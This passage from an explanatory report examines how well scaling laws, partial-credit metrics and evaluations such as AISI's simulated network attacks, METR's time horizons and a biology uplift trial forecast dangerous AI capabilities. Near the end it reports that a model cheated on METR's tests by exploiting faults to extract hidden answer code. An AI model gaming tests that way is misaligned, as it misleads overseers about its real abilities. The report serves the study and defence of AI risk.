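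Hu and colleagues prove that if a task requires several steps of reasoning and the success rate on each step follows the formula, progress eventually slows relative to the line, because the slowest-improving step holds back the whole task. The need for several steps would therefore not explain why progress on these tasks accelerated. They suggest instead that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task, and that a faster-improving mechanism takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results well, but the researchers fitted it afterwards and do not claim they could have predicted the acceleration. If they are right, a forecaster who sees only the early models may be measuring the slower-improving mechanism.

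### Forecasting when every existing model fails

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied a situation closer to the hospital developer's, in which all existing models perform at about chance level. They too found that measuring the probability of the correct answer didn't remove the jump on two common benchmarks. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

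The researchers fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and estimated the pre-training loss at which the ability appeared in each case. They then fitted this formula:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at the threshold, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the few examples an ordinary prompt might contain.

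Snell and colleagues made forecasts from versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On a test of exam questions and another of mathematical word problems, they could forecast the threshold when the first model to pass it needed about four times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. On two other benchmarks, the figure was only about twice as much. They also cite OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute but concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

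A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss, which allows for a considerable difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would become able to solve hard programming problems once their loss fell 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check the forecast against.

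The hospital developer could have tried something similar by fine-tuning its smaller models on records of simulated break-ins. If a small model could complete a break-in after training on a few hundred examples, the developer would have had reason to think that a larger model might do so without that training. But Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many different skills, as a break-in does.

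Another method doesn't require the model to attempt the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token from those before it. For example, they record whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still give a high probability to the right step when it is shown the earlier ones. In the hospital case, the expert's solution might be a security tester's record of a simulated break-in.

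Patel and colleagues calculated 80 measures of this kind for 18 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They combined the measures to rank the models on six difficult benchmarks, and tested each combination on benchmarks that they hadn't used to choose it. The average rank correlation with the models' true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 when the models were ranked by their loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they used early results from training runs to predict accuracy after up to 18 times as much compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

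Ranking models is easier than predicting how often they will succeed. A developer might learn from a ranking that its new model is better at break-ins than the old one, but not whether the new model will complete one in ten or one in ten thousand.

Some forecasts may have failed because researchers didn't tune their small models well enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much the model's parameters change at each step. With 4 combinations per size they found no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. The law was clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger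 ones, so a poor choice can hide a real trend.

That result is about loss, so to draw conclusions about abilities, Lourie and colleagues (2026) assume that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. Du and colleagues' results support this assumption, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can fail near a threshold, where some models had an ability and others with similar overall loss did not.

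### How post-training changes the forecast

Most of these forecasts are for models that have had only pre-training. A released system has usually had post-training as well, may reason at length before answering, and may use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. All of these make pre-training loss a weaker predictor of what the system can do.

Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, but in a long task the model must build on its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for finishing the task, so two models with the same pre-training loss may differ greatly in how often they finish. Longer reasoning also uses more compute each time someone runs the model, and a scaling law based on training compute doesn't include it.

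Tools can make a task easier. A model that can run code doesn't have to do a long multiplication token by token. Tools can also let a system check its work and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the system can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, even though the model's pre-training loss hasn't changed.

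In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their models and disagreed about how much can be learned from them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a common measure of progress, and argued that other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

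A Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the following approximate losses for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anyone who had forecast o1's abilities from its pre-training loss would have expected a model much like GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. oaoage also reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan used these examples to argue against relying on loss alone, so they may not be typical.

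Kaplan and Pachocki could both be largely right. Pre-training may provide most of what later techniques bring out, while loss remains a poor guide to what a particular release can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists advances outside pre-training among the difficulties with his proposal. He also notes that perplexity is far removed from the kinds of evaluation people can act on.

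Forecasts of loss can also go wrong if they rely on past trends over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. An outsider extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the newer models. This is consistent with scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute rather than to the date. OpenAI was better placed to forecast because it knew what it was planning to train.

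Trends in overall capability have changed pace too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that these caused it. A forecaster who had extended the trend from before 2024 would have predicted scores that were too low.

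Of the forecasting methods described here, the one by Patel and colleagues deals most directly with post-training, because it can rank finished reasoning models. But it has to run on the finished model, so a developer can't use it to predict what a round of reinforcement learning will add. In the hospital case, a forecast based on the smaller models would hold only if the larger one received similar post-training and tools. If the developer gave it more reinforcement learning or better tools, the intruder would have used a different system from the one forecast. Even without a forecast, the developer could still test the finished system on simulated break-ins before releasing it.

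## If harm requires complete success, does a smooth metric still give warning?

An intruder who reaches a hospital's important machines but fails to disable them may injure nobody. A developer sued over a successful break-in could accept the whole argument about metrics and still object to its use in court. Giving partial credit can turn a jump in scores into a smooth curve, but the developer could argue that patients are harmed only when an attack fully succeeds. On this view, the metric that tracks injury is the all-or-nothing one, which gives little warning.

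The objection doesn't apply to every attack, because an unfinished intrusion can still do damage if the intruder copies records or the hospital shuts down its systems as a precaution. But suppose injury does require complete success.

### A task of 20 steps

Imagine a break-in with 20 steps. The model has the same chance p of getting through each one, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of complete success is then p^20. A graded metric could instead record the average number of steps completed before the first failure, which is p(1 − p^20) / (1 − p). These figures, like the other worked examples below, are illustrations and do not describe any real model:

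| Reliability per step (p) | Average steps completed | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 18.0 | 82% |

When reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the average number of completed steps doubles, but complete success becomes about ten times as likely. A developer who ran the whole task 50 times with the weakest of these models would have a 56% chance of seeing no complete success.

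The patients can answer that the same formula predicts the jump. If the developer can forecast p and knows that the task has 20 steps, it can calculate roughly when complete success will become common. Even in those 50 failed runs, the developer would have seen the model complete about four steps on average, which is enough to estimate p.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

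number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693 steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point: the length of task a model can complete grows roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate per step. Somebody who sees accuracy on short tasks rise from 99% to 99.9% might think progress has nearly stopped, although the model can now complete tasks about ten times as long.

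### What the developer would need to know

The patients' answer works only if the developer's forecast of p is accurate. Suppose the forecast is 0.95 ± 0.02. The probability of completing all 20 steps then ranges from about 23% (0.93^20) to 54% (0.97^20). A small percentage error in p is multiplied by roughly the number of steps, so forecasts for longer tasks are less precise. Measuring a rate of 0.95 to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 independent trials, and forecasting the rate for a model that doesn't exist yet adds further error.

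The number of steps also matters. With a 95% chance of success at each step, a 10-step break-in succeeds 60% of the time and a 40-step one succeeds 13% of the time. A developer can count the steps in its own simulation, but a real hospital may have more or fewer defences. Windows on Theory raises a more basic difficulty: people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

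Steps also differ in difficulty, and an average can hide the hardest one. Suppose the model completes 19 steps 99% of the time each and the remaining step only 1% of the time. Its average reliability is 94%. If every step were that reliable, the model would succeed completely in about 30% of attempts, but the true figure is 0.8%. If the next model raises the hard step from 1% to 50%, complete success jumps to 41% while the average rises only from 94% to 97%. A developer watching the average would get almost no warning. A developer tracking each step separately would know which one was preventing success, but would still have to forecast when a model would master it.

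A developer who multiplies the success rates of individual steps may also underestimate the danger, because there may be another way to do the task. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined a method that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for testing dangerous capabilities. An evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the model at each one with the earlier work already done, and multiplies the success rates. Højmark and colleagues tried this on ten harmless tasks involving code, logic and mathematics, with 100 runs per milestone and 100 runs of each whole task. When they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, the estimate agreed with the actual success rate, within its margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the estimates were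 consistently too low, and on seven tasks the actual rate fell outside the margin. Models had reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out, and an intruder is also free to take any route that works.

### When failures are connected

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps are independent. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated business software. If the parts of a chain were independent, the models' success rates on separate parts would imply that they complete 41.4% of runs on 20-part chains, but they completed 74.4%. That comparison excludes two chains that no model completed. Some of the gap arises because the scoring checked only the final result and the earlier parts it depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones.

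Assuming that errors are independent can also overestimate success on longer tasks. *h1* (2025) reports on a model that solved 82.79% of single school mathematics problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 56.75% of chains of three, but it solved only 20.07%. Solving a longer chain seems to require abilities that a single problem doesn't test.

Sinha and colleagues found that models get worse as a task goes on partly because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same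 weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. A developer that had measured this decline in its older models and expected the same decline in a reasoning model would have underestimated the reasoning model.

A common cause can also connect the steps. Suppose 1% of hospitals run software with a flaw that lets the model through two separate defences, and the model fails at both everywhere else. Its success rate at each defence is 1%. If the steps were independent, it would get through both in one hospital in 10,000, but it actually does so in one in 100.

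Some researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it instead of counting steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This implies that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later accepted that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds.

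The choice between these two curves could greatly change a forecast. If a model completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate gives it a 0.4% chance of completing a break-in that would take an expert eight hours. A failure rate that falls in the way Ord now favours gives it about a 9% chance. Ord also notes that two curves which fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in how long a task can be if the model must succeed 99% of the time.

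Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't reveal what happens within a task. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. The successes on long tasks then come mostly from the easier ones, so the combined curve looks as if the failure rate falls over time. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising rates can all produce the same curve. Running each task several times can help distinguish these possibilities, because differences between tasks make runs of the same task succeed or fail together. When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, one release gave evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models, while the result for another release depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. For the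 hospital, a curve averaged over many tasks is therefore weak evidence about one particular break-in.

### Retries and saved progress

The calculation so far assumes that a single failure ends the attempt. If the model can instead recognise a failed step and retry it once, with an independent chance of success, reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. The gain disappears if the network locks the intruder out after the first mistake, or if the model fails the second time for the same reason as the first.

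It also matters what a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with k milestones, each with the same small chance p of success, and an attacker who can afford B attempts at individual milestones. When complete success is unlikely, its probability is approximately:

- B × p^k, if every failure sends the attacker back to the start
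- (B × p)^k / k!, if the attacker keeps all earlier progress

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Some progress in a break-in is likely to last, since an intruder who has stolen a working password may keep it after a later step fails.

The same test record can thus support very different claims about safety. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a model that has failed ten times at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make while the evaluator can still say, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of complete success is at most 1%. The number is at least 169 if failure erases all progress, but 10 if progress is saved. Both figures assume that the model's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in the real attack than in the test, which the test can't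 establish.

An evaluator can also miss complete successes by setting limits too low. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on long web-browsing tasks. The model completed 44.5% of them perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models appear to improve. If the hospital developer stopped its simulated break-ins early, some of the attempts that failed might have succeeded if they had continued.

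### What a person adds

The intruder in the hospital case could do some of the steps himself. In the earlier example of 19 easy steps and one hard one, the model succeeded alone 0.8% of the time. With help from a person who can always do the hard step, it would succeed 83% of the time. The developer would learn very little about this combination from a record of the model's failed break-ins alone, but could use the record for each step to see how much help the intruder needed.

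Estimating the model's own ability from tests with human help is harder. In another method that Højmark and colleagues examined, the model suggests several possible next actions, ranked by the probability it gives them, and an expert picks the first useful one. The method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)) at each step, where i is the chosen action's place in the ranking. Even if the expert always picks the top suggestion, each step halves the estimate, so 20 steps reduce it to about one in a million, although the model might have completed the task without the expert. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

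*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much a model adds to an attacker's existing skill. For a step in an attack, the estimator starts with the attacker's success rate without the model. The estimator then uses the hardest benchmark task the model can solve consistently to estimate the rate with the model's help, including a minimum and a maximum. Partial results are useful here because they give evidence about individual steps even when no model has completed the attack. But the estimate still depends on judgment, especially if the benchmark task differs from the real step.

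### A yes-or-no injury with a continuous probability

A break-in either injures a particular patient or it doesn't, but the probability of injury can take any value between 0 and 1. In the 20-step example, the probability of complete success rises from 1% to 12% to 36% as each step becomes more reliable. If a thousand intruders each had a 0.1% chance of success, the developer should expect about one successful break-in, even though each attempt would almost certainly fail.

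The risk can therefore grow gradually even when the harm requires complete success. Developers can also use repeated attempts to measure that risk without giving partial credit, as Hu and colleagues did.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a related method to predict failures after release. The researchers estimate the probability that a model will show the unwanted behaviour in response to each of a set of test questions. The largest probabilities grow in a regular way as the set gets bigger, so the researchers can use 1,000 questions to estimate how high the probability is likely to go among 100,000. The method doesn't predict what a larger model will do, but it could warn a developer that a failure absent from its tests of an existing model may appear once the public uses the system.

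### Three meanings of "threshold"

In arguments about sudden abilities, "threshold" often means a scoring rule, a physical or technical obstacle, or a level of risk that somebody has decided not to accept.

A scoring rule is part of the test, so lowering the pass mark from all 20 steps to 15 changes the scores without making hospitals any safer. A strict rule can also require more than the harm does. Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs on the 20-part chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, again leaving out the two chains that no model completed. In 169 of those runs, the model had made all the required changes to the software and failed only because its final answer was wrong or incomplete. Nearly all of the 169 came from two of the simulated settings, so the proportion may be unusual. Still, if an attack works by changing a system, a run like this could cause the full harm and score zero.

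A harm threshold is a real obstacle that exists whether or not anybody tests for it. For example, the hospital may have a separate backup system that keeps its records available until an intruder disables it too. An all-or-nothing metric tracks injury only if its pass mark matches such an obstacle. Knowing more about the obstacle makes the danger easier to predict, even if the injury happens all at once.

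People choose how much risk is acceptable, and the danger doesn't suddenly change at the level they choose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm and give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should let such limits inform their decisions but shouldn't rely on them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

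An imprecise forecast can still be useful if the developer has set a limit on risk. Suppose a developer has decided not to release a model with more than a 1% chance of completing the 20-step break-in. A forecast success rate of 0.95 ± 0.02 per step puts the chance of complete success between 23% and 54%, far above the limit. At 0.80 ± 0.02 per step, the range is 0.7% to 1.9%, and the developer would need better measurements to tell whether the model was over the limit.

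## What do tests of dangerous tasks show about partial and complete success?

Several organisations now record both how far an AI system gets through a dangerous task and whether it finishes. The tests closest to the hospital case come from the UK's AISI, which has models attack simulated company networks. Average progress in those tests rose for about a year and a half before any model finished, and models then began finishing sooner than the earlier trend suggested. In the biggest laboratory trial in biology, by contrast, novices with AI help got further than those without it but did not finish more often.

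### Simulated attacks on company networks

In AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 computers and must complete a 32-step attack to take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it soon after.

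| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | about 22 | 3 of 10 |

The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder. The count of complete runs comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also gives a result of 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

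Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even if Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally capable, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is more informative here because every run counts toward it, whether or not the model finishes.

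The averages also allow a rough check of the formula for tasks with many equally hard steps. Under that formula, a model that averages 16 of 32 steps should finish about 22% of the time, and one that averages 22 steps about 46%. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both did worse than this, but not by enough to reject the formula, because a model with a 22% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 8% of the time. Anyone who had done this arithmetic for Opus 4.6 would have concluded that complete success was already a real possibility, although no model had yet achieved it.

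Counting steps can overstate how close a model came to finishing, however. The best run in the study of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated at the time that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%).

Tests with a low token limit understated how close models could get to finishing. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular skill. AISI saw no sign of a plateau and expected Mythos Preview to improve further with more than 100 million tokens.

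A low score can also mislead people about what is limiting a model. In AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, the model must carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The latest models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the result was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had a similar problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The researchers could not tell from the curve whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

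### A harder network and a sharper jump

AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

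The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks much less abrupt in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. The average success rate on Irregular's end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zero Energy is a single network with one level of difficulty, so a model good enough to pass once may pass nearly every time. A collection of scenarios has many levels of difficulty, and the average rises as a model masters more of them. A developer that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on Zero Energy would have seen no successes, but with a varied set of scenarios it would have seen the model succeed more than a quarter of the time, even without giving partial credit.

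But test designers cannot always tell which tasks will be hard for a model. On Irregular's separate test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

These results do not measure how often the models would succeed against a real hospital. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, nobody defends the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Zero Energy is better protected, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching it either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse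 such work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

Other omissions make the tests too reassuring. An attacker may have a larger budget or better tools than the tester, or some skill of his own. RAND's researchers also saw one AI model build on another model's progress in the same target system, which saved time and money. A tester who starts every model from the beginning would miss that.

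### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the gap between test scores and real work is wider, because the work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is a set of multiple-choice questions about virology. Models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these benchmarks measure knowledge and short tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices who had AI help with the Virology Capabilities Test and seven other benchmarks. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions and 47 with one did the programming tasks, all on a computer.

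In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet only or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants worked individually on five tasks that together model how someone would produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure counted participants as successful only if they completed all three of the central tasks.

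| Measure | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI had a slightly lower rate of complete success than the other group. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or hindrance. With a baseline rate near 6%, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

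The partial results favoured AI. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final step of one task. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main measure.

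The step results could reasonably mean that AI help was moving people closer to finishing, so that better models or more time would have produced more completions. They could also mean that it helped with the parts that depend on instructions but left the real obstacles in place. The participants' records somewhat support the second reading for these models, which gave good step-by-step guidance on cell culture but often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

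The trial ended in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which may not make the same errors. It also did not test experienced biologists, teams, or anyone with more than eight weeks and a strong motive. It favored the AI group in one respect, because the models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some requests. The trial gives developers a reason not to treat a high score on a virology test as proof that novices can do the work, but it is much weaker evidence that a new model would not help novices.

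### How long a task can a model finish?

For general computer work, METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Each agent attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. Neither figure measures how long an agent can run unattended.

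Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these estimates from METR's data for three successive Anthropic models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

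Across the three models, both horizons grew a little less than fourfold, but at different times. Between the first and second models, the 50% figure more than doubled while the 80% figure rose by less than half. Between the second and third, the 80% figure grew faster than the 50% figure. The intervals overlap so much that some of this difference in timing may be noise. Still, a developer that followed only one figure could have thought progress was slow while the other was rising quickly.

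The more relevant figure for harm depends on how many chances an attacker has, but retrying helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts of the same kind would help mainly with the last group.

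The tasks are also too short to measure recent models well. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

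Such runs are hard to score when the task is dangerous. Finding the answer key to a test would not help anyone break into a hospital's network, but skill at finding unintended ways to complete a task might.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents the new version of METR's measurements, published in November 2026, which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI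 evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work depends on other people and on background knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. These differences matter less for a computer break-in than for most office work, because an intruder can usually tell whether a password works or a machine is under his control.

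### How early the warning came

The step counts in The Last Ones were a usable warning that complete success was coming, but a poor basis for estimating when. With the smaller token budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in 18 months, or about 0.45 steps a month. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Even if progress at that budget had been 59% faster, a straight-line projection would have put the next six steps more than eight months away. Mythos Preview gained those steps in about two months and completed three runs.

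AISI's forecasts from shorter tasks, which test particular hacking skills, also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the two models released in April then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

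Specialists made the same kind of error about general software tasks. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a high estimate of 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she described her forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to her high estimate.

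The choice of unit may explain some of these misses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling of task length as an equal advance can overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

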